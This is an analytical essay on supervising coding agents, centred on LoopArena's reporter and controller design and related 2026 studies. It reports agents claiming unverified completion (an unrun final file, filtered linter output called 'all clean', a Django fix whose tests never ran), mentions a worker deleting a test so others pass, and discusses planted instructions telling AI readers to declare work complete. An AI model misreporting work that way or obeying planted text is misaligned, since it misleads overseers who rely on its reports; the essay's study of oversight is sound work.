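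Another rule gives newer observations priority over older claims about the same state. Without it, a report can cite a test result as evidence for code that did not exist when the test ran. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program for repairing repositories produced the required reports in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version that the model had run. To be factual, the model would have had to report that earlier versions produced the reports and that it had not run the final version.

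In the same benchmark, reviewers found nine final reports unsupported, all of them claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a reporter with limited time should check claims of completion before admissions of failure.

A test run that finds no tests does not count as a pass, but the command can still finish without an obvious error. The reporter must therefore read the command, its output and its exit status (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) together. When the worker connects several commands, the shell usually returns only the last one's status, which can hide an earlier failure.

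Gao records a test's result as "unknown", rather than pass or fail, when the test runner fails before it reaches the test. In one Django task, an agent edited a function that the test runner called at start-up and used a name it had not imported. Neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent claimed a fix. When Gao used the original function during start-up only and then restored the agent's version, both ran and failed. Treating "unknown" as failure would also be unfounded, because the same procedure produced a pass in a variant constructed so that the fault affected only start-up.

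The reporter must also keep the requirements of the current assignment separate from those of the overall task. Under LoopArena's opening assignment, the worker must not implement anything yet. If a reporter listed this among the user's constraints, the controller might treat a temporary restriction as permanent. The opposite mistake can end a run too early. In the configuration example, the controller's assignment left out watch mode, so a reporter that mistook the assignment for the whole task could describe the work as finished while watch mode was still missing. Wang and colleagues therefore forbid the reporter from calling an open problem harmless or irrelevant just because the assignment did not cover it.

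These rules address real errors, but LoopArena does not show how much each one helps, because it does not score the reports for accuracy.

### Two faulty reports and their corrections

Two of Yang and colleagues' cases from SWE-chat show what the rules require. In r5260, an agent was trying to fix a plugin that hung when the coding agent OpenCode started. In r6827, an agent ran Biome, which checks code for errors and formatting.

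| Case | What the record contained | Faulty sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| r5260 | A test of the rebuilt plugin outside OpenCode, with a mock client | The plugin "should start normally." | The rebuilt plugin initialised in 19 ms in a standalone test with a mock client; no check has yet started it in OpenCode. |
| r6827 | One line kept from Biome's output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." | "All clean." | Biome checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but the command discarded the rest of its output, so the result does not show whether Biome found errors. |

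The test in r5260 succeeded and its result was accurate, but it used a mock client, a stand-in that imitates the program on the other side, so it did not involve OpenCode's actual services. The user tried again immediately, and the start-up still hung. The agent had expressed some doubt by writing "should", but had not specified what remained untested. The corrected sentence, which closely follows one that Yang and colleagues propose, is more useful because it names the missing check. They recommend that any claim of completion identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified.

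In r6827, Biome's output was also real, but the agent kept only lines containing "Checked". It combined the remaining line with successful build and localisation checks and reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages. "No fixes applied" means only that Biome changed nothing, so the code may still need fixes.

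LoopArena's practice of quoting whole turns would help here, because a turn includes the command as well as its output. A controller could see the filter in the command even if the reporter had overlooked it. A controller that saw only the output would have much less reason for suspicion.

A report can also be too cautious. In r7024, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but at one of them, a button on a chart, it had only imported the necessary code. Yang and colleagues argue that the correction should keep the places the agent had updated and name the button as the exception. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but hide finished work, which a controller might then assign again. They propose testing agents with overstated, accurate and over-hedged versions of the same report, because a score that penalised only false claims would reward a reporter for writing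 as little as possible.

Qwen3 made a related error in Gao's experiments. In one condition, it reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but reached the right verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to judge even though it had the facts it needed.

### A reporter with the worker's model and the worker's story

The reporter uses the same model as the worker, so it may make the same mistakes. LoopArena can't show how much a different reporter model would help. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with DeepSeek instead of Qwen as the worker, but they switched the reporter to DeepSeek too.

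The reporter also reads the worker's explanations together with the tool results. Advani's judges, which tended to believe confident closing messages, had only a transcript. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges could also be swayed when they were able to read an agent's full history, run code and tests, and inspect the workspace. A casual remark in the request, such as one from a user who had "only skimmed this" but thought the agent might not have finished, reversed roughly one in ten of the judges' correct verdicts. The judges still collected the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the suggested answer.

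The comparison with a reporter is imperfect. In that experiment, the suggestion came from whoever requested the verdict, whereas LoopArena's reporter reads the worker's opinions in quoted material and is instructed not to treat them as proof. This may weaken their influence, but the reporter may also read hundreds of the worker's messages instead of one passing remark. The controller has some protection because it can check the report against the tool results in the quoted turns, but those turns also contain part of the worker's own account.

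### What reading the code cannot show

LoopArena's reporter cannot run code, so it cannot confirm claims about how a program behaves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives examples of such checks. To confirm that a web service validates its input, the checker has to send invalid input and observe the rejection. To confirm a database migration, it needs the migration file, the resulting database structure and a test against an isolated copy. The reporter could find the migration file but could not run the test.

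If no recorded result covers the point, the reporter has to write exactly what has not been established and leave the check for another assignment. Evidence about running code therefore comes from commands the worker chose, and the worker can choose a poor test or filter the output, as in r6827, without falsifying anything. The tests also run on code the worker has been editing. In the Django case with the missing import, the worker's change had disabled the program that was supposed to test it.

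A reporter that could execute code would depend less on the worker, but it could also alter the state it was meant to describe, for example by creating files or changing a database. Running its checks in a disposable copy of the repository would avoid much of this but take more time and computing. The reporter would still need to choose suitable tests and interpret them correctly, which the judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* did not always do.

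### Records that tie each claim to its evidence

LoopArena's citations are labels in ordinary text, but several projects from 2026 store the connection between a claim and its evidence as structured data, which a program or a reviewer can examine separately. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) does this for sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Its software first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into pieces of work and adds typed links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from a final claim back to a file or test result.

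Fixed parsing rules produce the records, but the links are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues keep the two apart so that reviewers know which to trust more. They illustrate the system with one data-analysis session and one coding session. These examples show that such a record is feasible, but they don't measure how often its links are right. Khan and K S (2026) also separate an agent's claim of completion from proof of it in *Soei*. They ran a prototype on 45 real coding sessions containing 20,577 tool executions.

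Other systems focus on whether the evidence is authentic. For every tool call, NabaOS issues a signed receipt that the language model cannot forge, and it checks the model's claims against these receipts. For agents that browse the web, it also fetches the cited pages again, which caught 78.4% of invented URLs.

A report can attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Actions with Receipts* by recording the exact position of the claim in the agent's output, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the sequence of events that led to the claim. They combine these into a digital fingerprint, which no longer matches if someone changes or replaces any part. The check detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap claims, sources or runs. For claims moved to another context, the combined record detected 99% of the swaps, compared with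 18% for a citation with a separate activity log.

None of this establishes that the passage supports the claim, which Hu and colleagues test separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage, so "12 tests failed" supports "12 tests passed" because two of the three words match. The rule accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had designed to mislead it. A stricter check that looks for contradictions still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs. The tests mainly used question answering over documents, so these rates may not apply to code. The distinction between authenticity and support still does. In r6827, a receipt for Biome's summary line would have been authentic, but it would not have shown that the line supported the claim.

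Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to state what kind of support it was claiming. The model answers questions about images with the help of tools. For every sentence in its answer, it records the tool turn, the relevant piece of evidence and one of three relations: quotation, compression or inference. Each record receives a score:

record score = turn exists × evidence is genuine × relation holds

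Each record scores 0 or 1, and the training reward is the product of these scores, so a single unsupported sentence reduces the reward for the entire answer to zero. This is a strict version of the requirement that every claim have adequate support.

After this training, 93.61% of the model's output passed the traceability measure, up from 77.53% before the reward-based stage. The model also answered 78.23% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.94% for the same base model trained to use tools without keeping such records. But a language model wrote the reference records and another helped filter them, so part of the score may reflect agreement between models.

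Yu and colleagues also tested citations while preparing their data, by removing the cited evidence and running the evaluation again. If the answer and its record stayed the same, they discarded the example, because the citation had probably not been needed. A similar test could show whether a coding reporter relies on the tool results it cites. If it still wrote "the tests pass" without the test output, it would probably have taken the claim from the worker's narration.

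Links between claims and evidence cannot reveal evidence that nobody linked. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore also requires a list, fixed in advance, of what the evidence should contain, so that a missing item is visible and does not silently lead to a favourable conclusion. On 1,392 past records of agent evaluations, the method reproduced the result of a manual audit. LoopArena's numbered turns offer a much weaker version of this protection. A controller that receives E12 and E31 can tell that 18 turns came between them, but not whether any of those turns contained a failed test.

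## Why the reporter describes but does not recommend

LoopArena forbids its reporter to give advice, a rule that needs more explanation than the requirement to cite evidence. When the reporter finishes, it has read the worker's whole history and perhaps part of the repository, so it knows more about the state of the work than the controller does. A person in that position would usually offer an opinion, and the reader would usually want one.

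### What the rule covers

In their prompt, Wang and colleagues forbid the reporter to continue the coding task, recommend next steps, rank options, or decide whether the worker should continue, verify or stop. Under open issues, the reporter must state what is unknown or blocked, but not how to resolve it. Before submitting, it must remove any sentence that proposes future work, because "deciding the next assignment belongs to the supervisor" (the prompt's word for the controller).

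The worker's own proposals are a partial exception. Suppose a worker has written a *migration*, a script that changes the structure of a database, and ends its turn with "Next I'll run the migration." The reporter may mention this plan if the record is hard to follow without it, but must label it as the worker's unexecuted proposal. Without the label, the controller might think the migration had already run, or that the reporter was recommending that it run.

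Language models can confuse what an agent describes with what it proposes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the steps that coding agents said they intended to take. The researchers checked 50 passages by hand and found that 33 of the 171 steps the model listed were not in the text. Typically, the model had mistaken the description of a fix for an intention, or a plan the agent was describing for one it was proposing. A reporter reads the same kind of material and could make the same mistakes.

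The rule is also only an instruction in a prompt, and nothing in the form prevents a reporter from writing "the migration should run next" under open issues. Because the harness quotes every cited turn in full, a suggestion at the end of one reaches the controller in the worker's own words. Wang and colleagues tell the controller to treat quoted text as evidence and never as instructions, but the controller still reads the suggestion.

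### Description, evaluation and recommendation

Suppose that the migration belongs to a task that adds a field to a shop's customer records, and that the project has 41 tests. A reporter could write any of these four sentences:

| Sentence | Kind | What it depends on | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 of 41 tests fail." | Description | The output of one test run, and whether the code has changed since | Yes |
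| "The migration was never run." | Description | The whole history, since any turn could contain the run | Yes |
| "The failures are harmless." | Evaluation | What the three tests cover and what the task requires | Only if the task or the evidence establishes it |
| "Run the migration before stopping." | Recommendation | The facts, the task's requirements, and a prediction of what the run would do | No |

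The reporter can often replace an evaluation with the facts that led to it. If three tests fail after the worker's edits, the reporter may consider the failures harmless because the same tests failed before the first edit. It can then report that the tests failed both before and after the edits, and cite both runs. This tells the controller why the failures might not matter, but the controller can still decide that they do, for instance because the user had asked for those tests to pass.

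If the reporter writes "The migration was never run", the controller will probably assign the run. The rule permits this, because a report that had no influence on the decision would be useless. But the description leaves open whether the task calls for the run. The user may have asked only for the script, intending to apply it to the shop's live database later. If the reporter instead writes "Run the migration before stopping", it has already decided that the task calls for the run, and a controller that follows the advice could add a requirement that the user never set.

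Some sentences are hard to classify as description or recommendation. "The migration still has to be run" describes an unmet requirement if the user's request includes the run. Otherwise it is a recommendation worded as a description. A useful test is whether a reader could refute the sentence using the records and the text of the task. If refuting it would instead take an argument about what is worth doing next, it is a recommendation.

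Workers seldom say what they have not done. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' final messages, only 1,075, about one in twenty, were of this kind. A reporter that only condensed the worker's messages would therefore leave out many of the facts a controller needs, and might give advice to compensate.

### The argument for the rule

Wang and colleagues publish the rule but no experiment that supports it. The case for it rests on four premises:

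1. The controller cannot see most of what the reporter saw.
2. People and models tend to follow advice, even when it is wrong.
3. A reporter that works from the worker's history may share the worker's mistakes.
4. The controller can check a cited description more easily than it can check advice.

Together they imply that a recommendation can carry a mistake from the worker's history into the controller's decision, and that the controller is unlikely to notice. None is enough on its own, and there is evidence against each.

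### Who knows more

LoopArena is designed so that the reporter sees turns the controller does not. If the reporter recommended a step because of something in a turn it had not cited, the controller could not examine the reason.

The same gap can also be a reason for the reporter to recommend, because the agent that has seen more is usually better placed to give advice. The controller knows little that the reporter doesn't. The reporter can read the controller's assignments in the worker's conversation, and LoopArena's template for them has places for the controller's reasons and the number of turns left. The reporter mainly lacks the earlier reports, which the harness keeps in the controller's conversation.

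The controller is therefore no better informed than the reporter, so the rule against recommendations can be defended only if controllers would use the reporter's advice badly, or if the advice would be poor despite everything the reporter had read.

### What happens when people receive wrong advice

The most direct evidence about people comes from research on aircraft icing. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but pilots have trouble judging by how much. Of the 386 airline pilots who responded to a survey by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), reported in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although they cannot see the tail from the cockpit. The researchers were developing a system to estimate the effect of the ice from the aircraft's behaviour, and they considered two ways of presenting the result. A *status display* describes the icing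 and leaves the response to the crew. A *command display* recommends an action, so the crew does not have to work out a response from the diagnosis.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two displays in a flight simulator. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, one with a status display, one with a command display and one with neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the display was accurate, whether the pilot knew that kind of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

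Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none when it was inaccurate. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be safer unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable.

Crocoll and Coury found a similar result in 1990 with people who identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received status information, some received a recommendation, and some received both. Errors in the aid did less harm to the performance of those who received only status information.

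Both experiments support the rule, but wrong status information still worsened the pilots' performance, so leaving out advice does not make a description safe. The icing experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

In pooled results from 18 experiments on automation, the more the automation did, the better people performed while it worked (average rank correlation 0.51) and the worse they performed after it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). Six of the experiments, including the two described above, compared help with understanding a situation against help with choosing an action, and their correlations were stronger (0.68 and −0.90).

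The figure of −0.90 is weaker support for withholding recommendations than it appears, because it rests on at most four experiments and concerns breakdowns, in which the automation stops and a person has to resume a task without its help. The relevant risk with a reporter is that the advice keeps arriving and is wrong. The positive correlation of 0.68 is evidence against the rule, because people did better with help in choosing an action as long as that help worked.

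Jamieson and Skraaning question more generally whether anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. A long software project is closer to their complex systems than to a short laboratory task.

In a study that Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025, people judged whether an AI system's statements were factually correct, with help from an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its accuracy. This task is closer to a controller's work than the flight simulator was, because the participants were judging claims in text.

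### Whether a model would defer too

Some of the reasons people follow bad advice do not apply to a language model. The pilots had to act while the aircraft was losing performance, but LoopArena pauses the worker until the controller has decided. The poor results after breakdowns may come partly from lost attention or practice, but a controller receives the full Evidence Packet in every round, and its skills don't fade when a reporter makes suggestions.

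In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a casual remark swayed some of the model judges even though they could inspect the work. A controller can't inspect the work, and a reporter's recommendation would be a stronger cue than a casual remark because the controller knows that the reporter has read the whole history.

These results make it plausible that a controller would defer to its reporter, but they don't show how often. About nine in ten of the judges' correct verdicts stayed the same despite the remark. The judges only had to decide whether work was finished, while a controller also has to write the next assignment. A suggestion might influence the assignment more than it would a verdict, because many assignments are reasonable and the suggested one is ready to use.

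### Mistakes and plans taken over from the worker

Mistakes that the reporter shares with the worker affect its descriptions as much as its advice. If the reporter misjudges a broken fix as working, its description will be wrong whether or not it is allowed to recommend stopping. Shared mistakes are therefore a reason to distrust the whole report. They are a reason to ban advice in particular only if the controller can catch errors in descriptions more easily than errors in advice.

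A recommendation may also just repeat the worker's own plan, because the worker's history is full of its intentions and the step it already had in mind is the easiest one for the reporter to recommend. The controller would then receive that plan as if a second agent had arrived at it independently. If the controller agreed each time, the worker would be directing itself, with two extra model calls per round.

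The plan that reached the controller this way might also be narrow. In 535 of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent stated its plans both in a task list and in prose, and the two overlapped little (an average F1 of 0.275, where 1 is complete agreement). Agents tended to write the task list early and organise it around the user's request. The prose plans usually came later, after the agent had read the code, and covered only the next few steps. A reporter that adopted the most recent plan would probably recommend something local, such as tidying the function the worker had just edited, while a whole requirement remained untouched.

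Using a different model for the reporter might reduce the shared mistakes, though the reporter would still read the same plans. The case for letting it give advice would then be stronger, because the argument from shared mistakes would count for less.

### What the controller can check

If the reporter writes that 3 of 41 tests fail and cites the turn, the controller can check the claim against the quoted test output. Checking a recommendation such as "Run the migration before stopping" takes more than one record, because the controller would have to establish that the migration had not run, that the task requires it, that running it would not damage existing data, and that it matters more than any other remaining work.

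If a reporter gives reasons for a recommendation, the controller can check them as it checks any other description. It then only has to judge whether they justify the action, which is its job with or without the recommendation. A careful controller would therefore lose little if the reporter left the recommendation out, unless the reporter had thought of something the controller would not. If the recommendation is included, a careless controller might adopt it without reading the reasons.

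Descriptions can also be hard to check. For example, no single turn can prove that "the migration was never run". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accepted a claim of this kind only if nothing in the complete log touched the relevant file or command. The controller doesn't have the complete log, so it must either trust the reporter or assign a check.

Having access to evidence does not guarantee using it well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found plain records of an agent's actions cumbersome to verify. An interface meant to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A language model can read a long test log without getting tired, but it may still distort the evidence to fit a suggestion, as the judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* did.

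The premise therefore holds for claims about recorded events, which make up much of a good report, but fails for many claims about what is missing.

### When advice helps

The strongest objection to the rule is that it discards good advice along with bad. In the icing experiment, accurate recommendations improved the pilots' performance. Whether advice is worth having depends on how often it is right and on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that a correct recommendation improves the result by *g*, compared with no recommendation, and that a wrong one worsens it by *c*. If the reporter is right with probability *p*, advice helps on average when

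*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

If wrong advice does twice as much harm (*c*) as correct advice does good (*g*), the reporter has to be right more than two thirds of the time. The required accuracy falls if the controller recognises and ignores some of the bad advice, which lowers *c*, and rises if the controller would have made the right choice anyway, which lowers *g*.

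LoopArena's results give a rough idea of *p*. In one part of the benchmark, a model reads an Evidence Packet from a past run and tries to choose the best of four decisions. Wang and colleagues had determined the right answers beforehand by carrying out all four. Qwen3.7-Plus, the reporter in the main experiments, chose correctly in 97 of 160 cases (61%). GPT-5.5 was correct in 99 cases and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in only 69.

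If Qwen3.7-Plus offered these choices as recommendations and another controller always followed them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would improve from 69 correct decisions to 97, while GPT-5.5 would drop from 99 to 97. On these questions, banning advice would therefore hurt the weak controller much more than it would help the strong one. This calculation is crude because a real reporter has read the whole history and might choose better than a model with only the packet, and a real controller would not follow every suggestion. The totals also don't show whether GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus fail on the same questions. If they fail on different ones, a controller that could tell good suggestions from bad would make more correct decisions by considering both models' choices.

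Such a controller would need a way to judge when to trust the reporter, and knowing the reporter's average accuracy would not be enough. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 33 of 40 questions correctly on one source of tasks but only 23 of 67 on another, where random guessing would get about 17 right. Its recommendations could have sounded equally confident for both sources.

Hospitals are a counterexample to the rule. Many train their staff to hand over patients in a fixed order called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A nurse who telephones a doctor might report that a patient's blood pressure has fallen, mention yesterday's operation, say that she suspects internal bleeding, and ask the doctor to come at once. If she left out her suspicion and her request, the doctor would lose time and would not have the judgement of the person at the bedside. The format also gives junior staff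 a recognised moment to say what they think should happen, which they might otherwise hesitate to do.

A recommendation is safer and more necessary in the hospital exchange than in LoopArena's. The doctor can examine the patient, order a test or ask why the nurse suspects bleeding. LoopArena's controller cannot question the reporter, which the harness discards after each report. The patient may get worse during the call, whereas the worker is paused. The nurse is also a second person with her own training, while the reporter is another copy of the worker's model.

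SBAR offers a possible compromise because it separates the assessment and recommendation from the facts, so the listener knows when the opinion begins. A coding reporter could put its advice in a fifth field, and the harness could withhold that field until the controller had recorded a provisional decision. The controller would then have to form its own view first, although it could still defer to the advice afterwards.

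LoopArena uses the same reporting instructions in every run with a model as controller, so its results can't show whether the rule against recommendations helps or harms. In a first test, each controller could answer the 160 questions once as they stand, once with a correct recommendation added to the packet and once with a wrong one. Comparing the first condition with the other two would measure how much good advice helps and how much bad advice harms. At the prices Wang and colleagues used, one pass through the questions cost about $63 for all six controllers together, so the three conditions would cost roughly $190. Because the test would cover only single decisions, it would not show whether the effects add up or cancel out over a whole run.

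### Steering without advice

A reporter can also steer a controller without recommending anything, by choosing which true statements to include. For example, it can cite the 38 tests that pass and leave out that one requirement has no test. In LoopArena, the controller uses the report to decide whether the worker should continue, verify or stop. The reporter has this information, so it can identify which facts favour each choice.

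The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of this kind of influence in 2011. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case, knowing that the judge will see the result and convict only if guilt is likely enough. In the version for a coding agent, the controller initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the work being complete, and stops the run only if that probability reaches 0.9. The reporter's goal is to get the run stopped. It can tell whether the work is complete, and can give a favourable or an unfavourable report.

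If the reporter gave a favourable report every time, the report would contain no information. The probability would stay at 0.6 and the controller would never stop. The reporter does better by giving a favourable report for every complete job and for a share *q* of the incomplete ones. After a favourable report, the probability that the work is complete is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × *q*).

This equals 0.9 when *q* is one sixth, and a larger share would push it below the controller's threshold. Over 60 jobs, of which 36 are complete and 24 are not, the possibilities look like this:

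| Jobs that get a favourable report | Favourable reports | Share that are correct | Runs stopped | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Complete jobs only | 36 | 100% | 36 | 0 |
| Complete jobs and one in six incomplete jobs | 40 | 90% | 40 | 4 |

The selective reporter causes a stop in two thirds of all cases, and a tenth of those stops are wrong. The controller still reasons correctly. It knows how the reporter behaves, and 0.9 is the correct probability after a favourable report.

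The controller nevertheless does no better than if it had never stopped. Its threshold of 0.9 means that it counts one wrong stop as heavily as nine correct ones, so the four wrong stops cancel out the 36 correct ones. The reporter that gave favourable reports only for complete jobs would have led to the same 36 correct stops without the four wrong ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a reporter in this position loses nothing by announcing the action it wants. In the example, the controller would respond the same way if the favourable report were just the word "stop". A ban on recommendations would therefore achieve nothing with a controller that reasons perfectly and knows the reporter's habits. The ban can help only to the extent that real controllers fall short of this ideal, for example by giving advice too much weight, or that a detailed description lets them check something that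 the word "stop" would not.

There is no evidence that LoopArena's reporter slants its reports to get runs stopped. But a reporter that is merely too lenient has the same effect, because the arithmetic depends only on the pattern of reports. The controller is also unlikely to have an accurate estimate of the reporter's leniency, which makes matters worse. If it uses an estimate that one incomplete job in six gets a favourable report when the true figure is one in three, it will stop 44 of the 60 runs, and 8 of those stops, or 18%, will be wrong. Correcting for this would require measuring how often the reporter describes unfinished work favourably, which LoopArena does not do.

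If LoopArena's controller doubts a favourable report, it can assign a check and obtain evidence that the reporter did not select. The model does not include this option. The reporter still describes the result, but the controller decides what to check.

### When silence counts as evidence

In 1981, the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a different situation, in which selective reporting defeats its own purpose. The person with the information can stay silent but can't lie, because every statement comes with proof.

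Suppose that a task has ten requirements and that the reporter, which again wants the run to stop, can prove how many of them the work meets. If the work meets all ten, the reporter will prove it, so a controller that receives no number can conclude that the work meets at most nine. A reporter whose work meets nine then has a reason to prove that too, since the controller would otherwise expect fewer. Once reporters with nine disclose their number, silence implies eight or fewer, and the same reasoning continues downwards. In the end, every reporter discloses its number except perhaps one whose work meets none of the requirements, so the controller can treat silence as the worst case.

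In the persuasion model, the reporter decides in advance how closely its reports will follow the truth. In Milgrom's model, by contrast, the facts can be proved and the controller knows that the reporter has them, so the controller can tell when the reporter withholds them. LoopArena meets the first condition, that the facts can be proved, fairly well, because the harness copies the cited tool results and the reporter cannot alter them.

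It meets the second less well. In the configuration example, if the report doesn't mention a check of watch mode, the worker may have run a check that failed, or may never have run one. The controller can't tell which, so it learns little from the omission. A reporter can therefore hide a bad result by leaving it out, because the report also omits the many things that nobody tested.

Wang and colleagues instruct the controller to treat missing evidence as neither success nor failure, and to assign a focused check if the answer could change the next step. This avoids sending the worker to redo finished work whenever the reporter leaves something out. But each check uses worker turns, so the controller can't assign one for every gap.

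Reporters could show where evidence is missing by listing each of the task's requirements with either the record that supports it or a note that they found none. LoopArena's form does not require such a list. The controller can partly make up for this by checking the report against the original task, which it also receives, to find omitted requirements. It has no similar checklist for events that the task does not mention, such as the worker deleting a test so that the remaining ones would pass.

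## What the controller sees and what is kept from it

Whether a controller can notice a deleted test, or any other event that the report omits, depends on what else it can see. Four questions describe a controller's access to a run:

- Who selects the material it reads?
- Does the material include original records, such as test output, or only someone's account of them?
- Can the controller open a file or run a command itself?
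- What does it remember from earlier rounds?

Supervised agents differ on these points, and the differences determine which mistakes their controllers can discover.

### The Evidence Packet

According to the prompts that Wang and colleagues publish, LoopArena's Evidence Packet contains the task, the report, the cited turns and the turn budget. It also contains a note on which stretch of work the report covers and a reminder of the required decision format.

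The budget counts only turns, but a run also ends after two hours of worker time. A run that reaches the turn limit still gets its final tests and may pass, while one that reaches the time limit counts as a failure. A controller that keeps assigning slow test suites therefore uses up limited time that the packet doesn't show.

The controller does not receive the worker's full conversation, the repository, the reporter's intermediate work, the hidden tests that decide the result, or any reference solution. LoopArena withholds some of this only because it is a benchmark. A controller that knew the hidden test results could stop as soon as the tests passed, which no real user could arrange. Keeping the controller out of the repository also helps with measurement, because the controller can then affect the task only through its instructions. Someone building a supervisory layer for their own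 projects doesn't have this reason to deny the controller access to the repository.

The controller does not see the reporter's working, so it cannot check what the reporter finds by reading files. The reporter can cite only worker turns, because only they have labels. If the reporter opens a file and finds that a function is missing, the controller receives this claim but no record of the file, even though the claim may be the most recent observation in the packet.

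Some LoopArena tasks have several official checkpoints, and the worker's and controller's conversations both restart at each one. The repository carries over, but the controller loses any information from earlier checkpoints that isn't reflected in the files.

### Which source to believe

The sources in a packet can disagree. Suppose the report describes the tests of the secondary configuration store as passing, but the quoted output shows that one failed. Wang and colleagues instruct the controller to prefer the tool result, which the harness copied from the log, over the report, which is a model's reading of that log.

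This ranking can mislead the controller when a tool result is out of date. Suppose the store's tests pass in turn E20, the worker then edits the code, and the reporter opens the file and finds the lookup function gone. A controller that always preferred tool results would trust the test result, although the tests ran on the code before the edit. The prompt therefore also states that the latest report may update earlier ones. The controller has to work out when each observation was made before it can decide whether two of them conflict.

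The controller's past decisions rank lowest. The prompt includes a warning that they "are not evidence that the coding work succeeded". The warning is needed because the controller's conversation contains its own assignments, such as "Implement secondary-store support", and several rounds later a model could mistake an assignment for completed work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar tendency in coding agents, whose reports moved closer to the original plan as the work departed from it.

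The controller's own assumptions can also come back to it as if they were new information from the repository. The harness passes the controller's reasons and background notes to the worker along with the assignment. The next reporter reads them in the worker's history and may repeat them in its report.

### Why the controller must not obey quoted text

Quoted turns contain many instructions. A package installer's output may end with advice to run an upgrade command, and a project's documentation may include instructions for contributors to skip the slow tests. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a file or web page for any AI system that reads it to declare the work complete. Wang and colleagues tell the controller to treat all such text as "untrusted data", which it may assess but must never follow.

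Obeying such text would be especially harmful because the controller's decision becomes the worker's next user message, and the worker can edit files and run commands. A worker might ignore an instruction it found in a web page but carry out the same instruction if the controller assigned it. If a planted instruction made the controller choose *stop*, the harness would end the run immediately, without any action by the worker.

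The controller has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, so it can't run a planted command itself. But a correctly formatted decision can still contain a harmful assignment, and the rule against obeying quoted text is only a sentence in the prompt. The reporter gives some further protection by choosing which turns to cite. Planted text in an uncited turn reaches the controller only if the reporter repeats it, whereas a controller that reads the whole history sees all the planted text.

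### Other ways to inform a controller

A controller uses the least compute when it reads only the worker's closing message, and is most thorough when it reads the entire history. Two systems fall between these extremes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Alibaba team that built LoopArena, describes a manager that plans from independent inspections of the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a *meta-reasoning* controller, which keeps short notes and retrieves stored work when needed.

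| Controller | Who selects the material | Original records | Can it inspect or run anything? | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report only | The worker | None | No | Earlier closing messages, if the harness keeps them |
| Whole history | Nobody, since it receives everything | All | Depends on the system | Everything |
| LoopArena | The reporter | Cited turns | No | Earlier packets and decisions |
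| LongHorizon-Harness | An auditor | None, but the auditor's findings include evidence | No | A record of the task's state and all audit reports |
| Meta-reasoning | The controller | Stored worker outputs | It reads stored work and sends workers to do the rest | Its notes and the stored work |

LoopArena's fixed control is an extreme case of relying on the worker's self-report, because it ends the run when the worker declares the goal complete. On full tasks, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 31.25% for fixed control, 27.5% for a worker left alone, and between 24.17% and 36.25% for the six model controllers. Fixed control therefore did better than some controllers that read full packets. But it always sends the same instruction, so its result doesn't show how well a model would choose assignments from the worker's closing message.

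Such a model would have little information, since the closing messages that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned only about one action in eleven. The worker's opinion of its own work may not help much either. Dahal and colleagues asked workers to rate their confidence in each solution and recorded the controller's verdict after it reviewed the work. They measured how often each rating ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. For olympiad-style proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence scored 0.55 and the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 had almost no gap on one benchmark, so how risky it is to rely on self-assessment depends on the model.

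### Reading the whole history

A controller that reads everything doesn't depend on anyone else to choose what it sees, but on a long task it has to read a very large amount of text and find what matters in it.

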